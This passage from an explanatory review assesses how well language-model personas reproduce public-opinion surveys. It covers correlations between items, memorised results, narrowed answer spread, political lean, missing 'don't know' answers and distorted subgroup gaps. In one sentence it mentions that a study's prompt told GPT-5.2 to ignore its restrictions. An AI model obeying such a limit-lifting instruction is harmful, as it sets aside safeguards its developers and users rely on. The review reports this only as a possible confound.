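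The last column shows the same trade-off as models A and C. The random forest predicted individuals best, but its answers varied less than those of Qwen3.5 or gpt-oss. The averages also hide errors in opposite directions. The models' answers varied too little on whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good, with standard deviations only 0.32 to 0.46 times the real one, while those of gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 varied too much on the independence scale. Each person took the survey only once, so nobody knows how much better than 58.3% a prediction could be.

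### Correlations between items

A simulation can match the human results on every question separately and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Suppose half the population supports a carbon tax and half supports free childcare. The correlation between the two answers is 0.2 if 30% support both, and 1 if the same half supports both. The overall results for each question are the same in both cases, but a party campaigning on both policies would have 30% of the population fully on its side in the first case and 50% in the second.

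*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested these relationships with Phi-3-mini and the seventh wave of the WVS. The researchers simulated ten groups, including men, liberals and Germans, first with an ordinary persona prompt and then with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each trained further on Reddit posts by members of one group. OpinionGPT generally came closer to the human response distributions. The researchers also calculated the correlation for each of about 15,000 pairs of questions, once with human answers and once with simulated ones, and checked how closely the two lists of correlations agreed.

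| Source compared with the human data | Agreement between the two lists (1 = same pattern) |
|---|---|
| Human data with the links between questions shuffled away | −0.004 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 |
| Persona prompt | 0.158 |
| The other half of the human sample | 0.999 |

Both methods scored far closer to shuffled data than to a second human sample, and the method that did better on single items did worse here. However, each correlation came from the average answers of ten groups, so the test shows whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, not how opinions combine within individuals. Phi-3-mini is also a small model from 2024, so the results may not hold for larger or newer models.

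Bang and colleagues looked at individuals and used newer models. With personas that included party and ideology, answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in human samples. The correlations in two human samples differed by no more than 8%. The highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026. That model answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with one another. After the simulated answers were adjusted so that each item's overall result was right, the correlations on one survey were still 1.54 times the human level for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.43 times for Gemma 4.

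The European study also found this rigidity. Human answers to its 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, compared with about five for the simulated answers. Such errors affect any analysis that relates one answer to another, and simulated ANES data have produced wrong regression coefficients.

Averaging over all pairs of questions can hide errors in how answers correlate, because most pairs are only weakly related among people. Kumagae and Kaneko built a generator that drew each answer independently, based on the share of people who chose each option, so its simulated people had no consistent opinions. It still scored about as well as a second human sample on one summary measure of correlations.

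They therefore compared whole respondents, each represented by their answers to 100 questions. For each real person, they found the most similar simulated person and measured the distance between the two. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for real people compared with one another, so a second human sample should score about 1.

| Source of simulated respondents | WVS, United States | ANES 2024 |
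|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Independent draws from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Human shares plus correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

In these main tests, every model did worse than independent draws, which reproduce only the overall results. Both statistical generators used data from the same people they were tested on, so they show what is achievable with human data rather than what a researcher could do without it.

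### Results the model may have read

All of these comparisons assume that the model is estimating the human answers rather than recalling them. If a survey organisation published its results before the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, that text may include them. A good score could then come from memory, and would be weak evidence that the model can predict answers to questions nobody has asked yet, which are the ones users need a simulation for.

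The risk is greatest for overall results, which appear in press releases and news stories. Breakdowns by a single attribute are published less often, and individual respondents' answers are mostly in data files. Memory is therefore more likely to improve a simulation's overall results than its subgroup results or its predictions for individuals. The GPT-3 study fits this pattern, since its overall error was largest for the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training text ended. But with only one such election, we can't tell whether the error was larger because the model had no memory of the result or because the election was harder to predict.

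Researchers often cannot rule out leakage. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-4o mini may have been trained on summary results from the 2022 survey used to test it. The survey results used in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) came out in February 2024, after GPT-4o mini's reported training cutoff but before those of the other three models. The researchers changed the information in the prompts to test whether the models were repeating published figures or relying on that information.

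Asking a model to recall survey results does not settle whether its training data included them. Doudkin named each survey and question and asked three models for the published figures, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. None of the 180 responses gave a figure. When he removed that option and asked for a best recollection, two models gave figures. Their average errors were 7.11 and 7.27 points, compared with 7.65 and 8.84 when he had asked for an estimate. The models had evidently not memorised the tables, but they may have retained some information from them.

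Unpublished subgroup results make a better test, so Doudkin calculated new ones. A model that simply repeats published national figures looks perfect on a national question but is off by several points on an unpublished subgroup. The safest approach is to record the predictions before the survey begins or before anyone releases its results. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test of this kind, and the Silicon Sample Benchmark collects predictions for a very large study before its results are out.

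Opinion can also change between surveys, as it did on the environment and growth. For any question that pollsters repeat, a simulation should therefore beat another baseline, the last published result.

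## Errors in overall results

Simulated surveys are best at estimating overall results, and on some questions they come within about two points of a real poll. But simulated people answer too much alike, may lean to one side politically, and almost never choose "don't know". Their answers are least accurate on questions that are new or that pollsters rarely ask.

### Answers that are too alike

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simulation can produce accurate averages and still be poor. In this early test, run in 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo stood in for 7,530 people who had answered the 2016 or 2020 ANES. Each persona gave the respondent's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model rated 16 groups, such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants, on a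 "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). It did this 30 times per persona, producing 3.6 million ratings.

The groups ranked in nearly the same order by average simulated rating as by average human rating, and each simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human one. That is a lenient standard, though, because one standard deviation was roughly 20 points on this scale. The simulated ratings also varied much less than the human ones on some questions, especially those about racial and religious groups.

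Bisbee and colleagues showed the practical cost of this by using the simulated data to plan a survey. The survey would test whether partisans' preference for their own party had grown since 2012, when they rated it 47.4 points warmer than the other party. To have a 99% chance of detecting a change of d points when people's answers have a standard deviation of s, a survey needs roughly

n = ((1.96 + 2.33) × s / d)²

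respondents. In ANES, d was 7.8 and s was 31.4, which gives about 300 people. In the simulated data, d was 12.5 and s was 16.1, and the researchers calculated that 33 people would be enough. The reduced spread accounts for a factor of 3.8 in this difference and the overstated change for a factor of 2.6. If a researcher trusted the simulation and surveyed 33 real people, the chance of detecting the real change would be about 30%.

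The simulated relationships between attributes and ratings were also unreliable. The researchers ran the same regressions on human and simulated ratings, and 48% of the simulated coefficients differed significantly from the human ones. Of those, 32% had the opposite sign, which is about 15% of all the coefficients. An analyst using the simulated ratings might conclude, for example, that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel cooler.

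The results also changed with the prompt and the date. Leaving politics out of the persona greatly increased the error in ratings of the parties, liberals and conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims, but hardly affected ratings of racial groups. The researchers ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were much like April's, but by July, after OpenAI updated the model, the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest slightly cooler. OpenAI withdrew the older version that September, so nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly.

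Bisbee and colleagues considered this an easy test because it used a famous American survey from years that the model's training text covered. The model often did worse on other questions and in other surveys.

Models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo also produce answers that vary less than real people's. Dalloul and Pfeifer's working paper *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, summarised in their Towards Data Science article *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026), compares two versions of Llama 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o with three surveys of inflation expectations. In 2020, the median respondent to the New York Federal Reserve's consumer survey expected prices to rise by about 3% over the following year, and the simulated median was also about 3%. But 95% of the simulated answers from one Llama 3 model fell within a two-point window, while real answers ranged from about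 −25% to +27%. In the human surveys, 44% to 70% of respondents gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one, while practically none of the simulated respondents did.

Dalloul and Pfeifer think the models were recalling published inflation figures instead of simulating what different people believe. Detailed personas did not help, nor did telling the models to ignore events after a certain date or not to look up statistics. So the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to forget official inflation figures and published survey averages, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Before this training, 92% of the model's answers were identical and none was more than three points from the most common answer. Afterwards, 24% were identical and 43% were more than three points away, close to the 44% in the New York survey.

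This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because training a model to get some facts wrong may scatter its answers regardless of which facts they are. Making the model unlearn unrelated statistics would be a useful control. The personas' answers also didn't vary in the same way as people's. For example, the retrained model predicted the highest inflation expectations for personas with degrees, contrary to the pattern among people. A second unlearning method scattered the answers just as widely, but its personas did not revise their expectations realistically when given new information. Rillo (2025) also found that simulated inflation expectations followed the survey average without reproducing the disagreement between people.

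On a numerical question, the average can be right even if every persona gives the same answer. But when personas choose between options, too little variation in their answers distorts the overall result by producing an oversized majority, like the 98.8% of GPT-6-sol personas who chose dedicated housing supply. The comparisons of base and post-trained models showed that post-training is one cause of this reduced variation.

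### Political lean

A model that always answered like one part of the population would make predictable errors. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with those of different groups of Americans. Models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, educated and wealthy people than like the population as a whole, according to *AI Political Opinions Differ From Most Americans*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study.

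The lean was modest in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the only model for which the summary gives figures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.718 for similarity to Democrats and 0.679 for similarity to Republicans. When told to answer as a member of each party, it scored 0.767 and 0.748. The personas roughly halved the difference between the parties, but the model still fell short of matching either. When Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as an "average" citizen, its answers were also closer to those of Democrats.

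Models' biases are not only political. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models, without a persona, World Values Survey questions that men and women answer differently. The models' answers were slightly closer to women's. In *AI as Respondent* (2026), five models overvalued harmony and respect when judging what makes an ideal family, and they disagreed with one another less than people did.

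Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias*, dispute the idea that models reflect the views of a particular social group. If a model answered like a wealthy liberal, its errors would lean towards the views of wealthy liberals on every topic. Boelaert and colleagues found a strong bias and too little variance on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from one topic to the next. They call this pattern machine bias, and conclude that critics are right to distrust simulated respondents but probably wrong to attribute the errors to one group's views.

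The disagreement matters because researchers can correct a consistent lean by measuring it on questions with known human answers and subtracting it from the model's results on other questions. Suppose a model overstates the liberal answer by b points on average, and its errors on individual questions vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ. The typical (root mean square) error is √(b² + σ²), and subtracting b reduces it to σ.

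| Average lean (b) | Variation between questions (σ) | Typical error before correction | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 points | 5.4 points | 2 points |
| 5 points | 10 points | 11.2 points | 10 points |

The model has the same liberal lean in both rows, but the correction is worthwhile only in the first. The two views are compatible because a model can lean left on average and still make errors on particular questions that no overall correction would remove.

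Tests described earlier suggest that errors can lean consistently in one direction or change direction between cases. GPT-4.1-mini chose the environment over growth too often in all three countries where Chapala and colleagues tested it, which looks like a consistent lean. But GPT-3 underestimated the Republican vote share in 2012 and 2016 and overestimated it in 2020. In *Survey Respondent Surrogates?*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found no clear ideological lean in GPT's attitude scores, although its answers varied less than people's.

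Some apparent leans may also come from the way researchers measure them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that a model answering almost at random will seem to represent whichever group's answers are closest to an even split. If one group divides 52 to 48 on a question and another divides 80 to 20, random answers will be closer to the first group's. To show a real lean, researchers need to check that the model's answers match a group's on questions where that group is far from evenly divided.

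### Missing "don't know" answers

Many people tell pollsters that they don't know when asked about unfamiliar issues, but simulated people rarely give that answer. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared simulated answers with a June 2025 survey of 1,500 American adults by the polling company Verasight. The personas included party and ideology. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of the OpenAI models tested.

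| Question and answer | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's performance: approve | 42% | 39% |
| Trump's performance: disapprove | 55% | 60% |
| Trump's performance: don't know | 3% | 0% |
| Zoning: limit local rules to allow more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Zoning: leave local rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Zoning: don't know | 29% | 0% |

Part of the problem was the prompt, which asked for each persona's most likely answer. If 29% of every group would answer "don't know" and a larger share would choose some other answer, "don't know" would disappear from the results even if the model had the probabilities exactly right. The same would happen to any answer that is not the most common choice in any group.

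However, the missing answers don't explain the whole error on zoning. Among people who gave an opinion, 39% wanted to limit local rules and 61% wanted to leave them unchanged. The model's figures were 59% and 41%, so it also got the majority view wrong.

In a later test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of every option, which keeps minority answers in the results. The prompt also suggested "don't know" rates of 2–5% for familiar questions such as presidential approval and 18–35% for obscure policies. This guidance may well have made the results more realistic, but it means the test can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have produced plausible "don't know" rates on its own.

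### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight, which has published a series of these comparisons, sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulations cannot replace them. However, its reports include the prompts and the questions on which simulation worked well. Doudkin, who has an interest in selling synthetic panels, also found that personas often added little, so it is less likely that Verasight's interests alone explain its negative results.

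In the 2025 test, the average error ranged from 4 points for GPT-4o-mini to 23 points for the worst model. GPT-5, released while Morris was preparing the report, did worse than GPT-4o-mini. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, then tried to improve the results with step-by-step reasoning, voting records, GPT-5 and each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs. A different combination worked best on each of three questions. The best combination for the 2026 congressional vote came within one point of the survey but was the worst for Trump's approval rating. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status, the error was still 11.3 points with GPT-5 and all the added information. That question had no "don't know" option, so missing "don't know" answers cannot have caused the error.

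The errors were much larger when outside researchers chose the questions. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, put their questions to 2,000 people and to matching GPT-5.2 personas. Across 52 single-answer questions with a total of 305 options, the average error was 14.5 percentage points per option. With about six options per question, that means the model placed more than 40% of answers under the wrong option. The average error was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care.

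The error varied widely between questions. It was 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests, 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American, and 3.8 on interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park, but 30 on people's own experiences of inadequate medical care and 33 on whether employers respect online degrees. The personas did so poorly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left those questions out of the averages. The personas never chose 24 of the 77 options on those questions, including one that 40% of people had chosen. The prompt told GPT-5.2 to ignore its restrictions, which may have affected its answers.

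Morris and Leff conclude that the model hedged towards an even split. When they plotted the simulated shares against the human ones, the slope was 0.82, so a ten-point difference between human shares corresponded on average to about eight points in the simulation. The slope alone is weak evidence of hedging because it depends on accuracy as well as spread. It equals the correlation between the two sets of shares multiplied by the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the human one. If the correlation were 0.7, for instance, a slope of 0.82 would mean that the simulated shares varied more than the human ones.

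For the June 2026 test, Verasight tried to build the best simulation it could. Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 personas from census records. They gave each one a party, ideology, past vote, view of their finances and news source, using statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews. GPT-5.4 then gave probabilities for the answers to 16 questions, and the researchers weighted the results as in a normal poll. Because the questions have different numbers of options, the last column of the table below gives the share of all answers that the simulation put under the wrong option.

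| Question | Options | Average error per option | Answers under the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Cost of military operations in Iran | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| More parties in Congress | 3 | 5.2 points | 8% |
| January 6 pardons | 3 | 5.4 points | 8% |
| High-skill immigration | 5 | 4.1 points | 10% |
| Likelihood of voting | 5 | 4.3 points | 11% |
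| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 points | 13% |
| Tariffs | 5 | 5.3 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 points | 16% |
| Single-payer health care | 5 | 6.5 points | 16% |
| Higher taxes on companies and the rich | 6 | 6.1 points | 18% |
| Taxes and spending in the federal budget | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| Willingness to vote for a new party | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
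| How much people had heard about US strikes in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

The average error was 6.6 points. On the first two questions, the error was close to the difference that Morris and colleagues would expect between two real polls of 1,000 people. This is a success, but it is due more to the human data than to GPT-5.4. The researchers weighted the personas to match the political make-up of the same pool of interviews that supplied the correct answers, and party, ideology and past vote almost determine the answers to these two questions.

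Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, and party predicts the answer. Either fact could explain the good results. The Trump Land question helps to separate them, because the error was small even though the training data is unlikely to include a poll about an imaginary theme park. This suggests that a strong link with party can be enough for an accurate result without published polls. But it isn't always enough, since both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 missed by about ten points on deportation, a prominent issue that divides the parties. The Venezuela question was difficult for two reasons: the strikes happened after the model's training, and party is a poor predictor of how closely somebody has followed the news.

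Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as the weighting formula predicts when the model's probabilities are wrong. Morris and colleagues attribute 3.6 points of the error to the step that assigned political attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That subtraction assumes the two errors add up, but they could partly cancel or make each other worse.

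Changing the model made little difference in this test. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini were about equally accurate. Combining GPT with Claude left the average error almost unchanged, which suggests that the two model families make some of the same mistakes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more, reducing the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, although other studies found little or no benefit. The new simulation was much more accurate on strongly partisan questions than Verasight's first attempts, but the company changed the personas, prompt, method and model together, so the newer model's contribution can't be isolated.

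### Matches that memory cannot easily explain

Other researchers have had more success. Sun and colleagues, for instance, closely matched the 2020 presidential vote, and the match held up when they reversed the order of the candidates' names. A harder test is whether a model can match survey results that could not have been in its training data.

In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo imitate respondents to the Bank of England's survey of inflation attitudes. They gave the model price information like that available to the public at the time, and its answers followed the overall survey results at short horizons. Its training text ended in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation, so it could not have memorized the later results. A model may therefore be able to estimate how the public will react to new circumstances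 if the prompt describes them.

Telling a model to forget what happened after a given date is a poor substitute for using a model whose training text ends at that date. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. Yet when prompted to forecast the past as if it were the future, the model did about as well as standard methods. These were economic forecasts without personas, but simulated surveys of past years face the same problem. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) used a model to extend a survey of inflation expectations from ten human waves, conducted from 2018 to 2023, to more than fifty waves going back to 1990. They report that new information affected the model's answers much as it affected people's, at a thousandth of the cost. Most of the added waves, though, have no human answers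 to the same survey to check against.

Models may also predict changes in opinion better than overall levels of support. Bickley (2026) describes a *Nature* study by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results of 70 American experiments involving almost 120,000 people. An experiment compares groups that received different information, so an error common to both groups cancels out. If a model puts support for a policy at 70% without a message and 75% with it, and the true figures are 50% and 55%, it predicts the 5-point effect correctly but overestimates support by 20 points in both groups.

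Tests of models from the second half of 2026 still show mixed results. On the seven policy questions described earlier, GPT-6-sol's personas missed the human results by an average of more than 30 points. *HouseholdBench* (2026), published in October, reports better results for Claude Fable 5.1 on predicting household outcomes and beliefs in five areas of economic behaviour. The model came close to XGBoost, a prediction method related to the random forest, but did not beat it overall. On some numerical tasks, small open models given further training did better than the leading models when researchers combined 16 predictions for each answer. The benchmark used different questions and measures from Verasight's, so its results don't show how far the errors on unfamiliar opinion questions have fallen. Running Fable 5.1 on Verasight's 16 questions with the same personas and prompt would give a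 direct comparison with GPT-5.4, provided the answers were not in Fable 5.1's training text.

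## Errors in subgroup results

Simulated surveys usually make larger errors for subgroups than for the whole population. When Morris and colleagues put their 16 questions to GPT-5.4 personas in June 2026, the average error was 6.6 points overall, but 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Some of the subgroup errors evidently had opposite signs and cancelled out in the overall result.

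### Spread within groups and gaps between them

Simulated members of a group may agree with one another too much (loss of spread), and the gap between two groups may be too small (compression) or too large (exaggeration). One model can make all three errors on different questions, and a single fault can cause all three.

Suppose a survey asks people to rate two policies from 1 to 10, and the researcher counts any answer above the midpoint as support. The average ratings of two equal-sized groups differ by one point on both policies. Within each group, real answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A model gets both groups' averages right, but its answers within each group have a standard deviation of only 1 point.

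| Policy | Group averages, real and simulated | Real support | Real gap | Simulated support | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | 5.0 and 6.0 | 42% and 58% | 16 points | 31% and 69% | 38 points |
| Cleaner rivers | 7.2 and 8.2 | 75% and 86% | 11 points | 96% and nearly 100% | 4 points |

Narrowing the answers, like lowering the temperature, widens the gap on the wealth tax, where the averages lie on opposite sides of the midpoint. It shrinks the gap on cleaner rivers, where both averages lie above the midpoint and support becomes almost unanimous.

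A model may also get the averages wrong by giving an attribute too much or too little weight. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, responded strongly to a persona's party and ideology and only weakly to its other attributes. Such a model could exaggerate the difference between Democrats and Republicans and understate the difference between churchgoers and everyone else.

A narrower range of answers doesn't always change a study's main conclusion. In October 2026, Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* compared AI-generated respondents with a survey of 604 people. Both led to the same conclusion, but the AI-generated respondents gave far fewer distinct answers. That may not matter to someone who needs only the most common answer, but anyone looking for unusual views would miss many of them.

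### Exaggerated differences

In a report published on September 30, 2026, Pew used digital twins to test whether AI-generated survey data can duplicate the results of high-quality polls. According to Smith, the twins estimated overall opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

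Those two tendencies could have the same cause, because the model in the table above produces both just by narrowing its answers. Twins that relied on stereotypes could also produce both. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare the average and the spread within each group as well as the percentages.

Chen and colleagues measured exaggeration in four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on the same General Social Survey and World Values Survey items they had used to test predictions about individuals. For each question, they asked how much of the variation in answers a single attribute accounts for:

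η² = variance between the groups' averages / total variance

η² is 0 if all groups have the same average answer and 1 if everyone's answer depends only on their group. The researchers calculated η² for real and simulated answers and defined a stereotyping index as the simulated value minus the real one. The index's median was above zero for every model on both surveys.

Some simulated results greatly overstate the link between political views and other attitudes. Among real Americans, political views accounted for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60–69% in the models. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% among people and up to 67% in the models. The share of real respondents with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so someone relying on the simulation would have greatly overestimated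 the political division.

A high η² can result from a loss of spread as well as from exaggerated distance between groups. In the example above, η² is 4% for real people and 20% in the simulation on both policies, although the simulated averages are exactly right. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the gaps directly. For each question and attribute, they took the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median simulated gap was 2.3 times the real one on the General Social Survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across the four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the real gap.

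The researchers then considered a company or campaign looking for the group most likely to hold some opinion. Sonnet's simulated answers pointed to the wrong group for 50% of the combinations of question and attribute on the General Social Survey and 72% on the World Values Survey. In 28% of the combinations on the World Values Survey, the simulated gap between groups was at least 25 points when the real gap was 10 or less. On one question about whether government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while the simulated answers differed by 74.

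Some of this inflation probably comes from chance. The human figures used the full survey files, but each question had only about 100 simulated respondents, or about 14 in each of seven political categories if spread evenly. If those personas answered a yes-or-no question at random, the highest and lowest categories would still differ by about 35 points on average. The typical gap ratios and the count of invented divisions may therefore be too high. Chance can also make the wrong group score highest, though this is a small error where the real groups hardly differ. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 74-point gap, which has a 95% interval of 60 to 86 points.

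Exaggeration also appears in studies with other designs. Bang and colleagues found party gaps 1.39 to 2.23 times as large as the real ones, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the post-trained models they tested roughly doubled the distances between groups. The problem is not limited to party politics. Shor and colleagues cite work by Neumann and colleagues (2024) in which models exaggerated the difference between men's and women's opinions about the harms of misinformation.

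Larger models did not exaggerate less in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The table gives the median stereotyping index when each persona chose one answer.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.051 | 0.136 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.107 |

Within each family, the larger or more capable model had the higher index on both surveys. A more capable model may be better at recognizing the identity in the prompt but no better at judging how much that identity matters. But two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since Sonnet 4.6.

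### Compressed differences

GPT-5.4 made the opposite error in Verasight's June 2026 test. According to Morris and colleagues, the model pulled every party's results towards an even split, which helps explain how the errors for Democrats and Republicans could cancel out in the overall result.

A year earlier, Verasight had found that GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points, according to Futurism, a technology news site. The difference between the two results may be partly due to a change in question format. The earlier test asked for each persona's most likely answer, which can turn a 75% majority within a group into near-unanimity. The later test asked for the probability of every option, and a model may spread those probabilities too evenly. The model and the personas also changed between the two tests, so the format is only one possible cause.

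Chen and colleagues compared the two formats using the same models and found no consistent effect on exaggeration. When Llama 3.3 70B gave probabilities instead of a single answer, its median index fell from 0.051 to 0.031 on the General Social Survey and from 0.136 to 0.054 on the World Values Survey. Sonnet's rose from 0.081 to 0.104 on the General Social Survey and barely changed on the World Values Survey. Asking for probabilities did bring the overall response distributions much closer to the human ones in almost every case, so a researcher who checked only the overall results would wrongly think that the new format had fixed the exaggeration.

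Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups depending on the topic of the question. Ratto tested three leading models with personas on ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups differed by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. On particular questions, the models erased differences in access to services and other aspects of people's lives, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity.

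One possible reason is that people often mention their identity when they write about politics or values, but are less likely to state their income or education when they write about waiting for a doctor. A model trained on such text would learn to link demographic traits strongly to opinions but weakly to experiences. Ratto's results fit this explanation but don't test it.

Models also distorted groups differently, sometimes erring in different directions for the same group on the same question. This makes the errors hard to correct with a simple rule. Halving every simulated gap, on the assumption that each is twice its true size, would improve some results and make others worse. For instance, halving the 4-point gap on cleaner rivers would take it further from the real gap of 11 points.

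### Less accurate than the survey average

Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. Doudkin's tests on narrow groups of Americans had a similar result. This may seem surprising, because a model told a persona's age, education and income has information about groups that the survey average lacks.

Exaggeration can cancel the benefit of that information. Suppose 50% of all respondents and 56% of one group favour a policy. The survey average is 6 points too low for the group. A model that gets the overall result right but doubles every difference predicts 62%, which is 6 points too high. In general, let d be the group's real difference from the overall result, k the factor by which the model multiplies such differences, and b its error in the overall result. If there are no other errors,

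model's error for the group = b + (k − 1)d

Using the survey average as the estimate for a group gives an error the size of d. When b is zero, the model is more accurate than the survey average only if k is between 0 and 2, so a model that doubles every difference (k = 2) is exactly as inaccurate as one that gives every group the survey average.

An error in the overall result can be just as damaging. If the model in the example gets the group's 6-point difference right but puts everybody 7 points too high, it predicts 63%, which is one point further from the group's true figure than the survey average is. Real differences between groups are often only a few points, so a fairly small overall error is enough to make the model less accurate than the survey average.

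Ratto found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Shifting every group's result by the same amount, or shrinking all the differences in the same proportion, would not put the groups in the right order. This limits the models' use on questions with no human answers, where a model less accurate than the survey average could still be useful if it showed how groups differ.

### Which groups have the largest errors

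Early work on bias was about which people a model's answers resembled. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that the answers of models trained on human feedback resembled those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Their dataset, OpinionQA, used questions from Pew's American Trends Panel.

Ratto's study, three years later, found the largest errors in nearly the opposite groups. Across all the questions, models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The prompts included these attributes, so describing a disadvantaged person was evidently not enough to make the answers as accurate as those for a better-off person.

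Ratto warns of harm if people use such models in policy design or in health and employment counselling. For instance, an agency might simulate low-income residents to find out whether they can get clinic appointments. If the model gives them much the same experiences as everyone else, the agency will conclude that there is no gap in access and overlook the people it was trying to help.

Sampling error in the surveys may account for some of the larger error for minorities, because they are often small groups. Sampling error is less likely to explain the results for people with less education or lower incomes, who are numerous in most surveys.

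The same caution applies to Verasight's 2025 test, which used a survey of 1,500 adults. The data site FlowingData quotes an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later put the average subgroup error at 10 points and said it could reach 30 for the smallest groups. If Black respondents made up an eighth of the sample, there were about 190 of them, and the survey's 95% margin of error for that group was at most 7 points. The 15-point error on disapproval of Trump is well outside that margin. But a group of 30 people has a margin of up to 18 points, so more than half of a 30-point error could be noise in the survey.

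A liberal lean in the model does not easily explain the large errors Smith reported for Republicans, because the model also exaggerated the gap between the parties in the same test. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would choose the liberal answer. A model that exaggerates the gap might estimate 90% and 10%. Adding a lean of 5 points towards the liberal answer makes these 95% and 15%, which is 15 points off for Democrats and only 5 for Republicans. On questions where a model exaggerates the party gap, a uniform liberal lean should therefore make its errors larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

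A likelier reason is that the models have a less accurate picture of Republicans than of Democrats. When asked for percentages directly, Claude Opus 4.6 also made larger errors for very conservative Americans than for very liberal ones. But in Verasight's 2026 test, GPT-5.4's average error was about two points larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

### Rare combinations

Shor and colleagues found that their 18 models performed substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans, although advocates often present small groups as the method's best use.

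The reason seems to be that the models rely heavily on party. They did so on every issue in the study, and there was much less evidence that they used other attributes accurately. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 25% of white Republicans and 55% of Black Republicans support a policy, and that the party is 98% white and 2% Black. Support among all Republicans is then 25.6%. A model that gives every Republican persona a 25.6% chance of supporting the policy is right for Republicans as a whole and less than a point off for white Republicans, but 29 points too low for Black Republicans.

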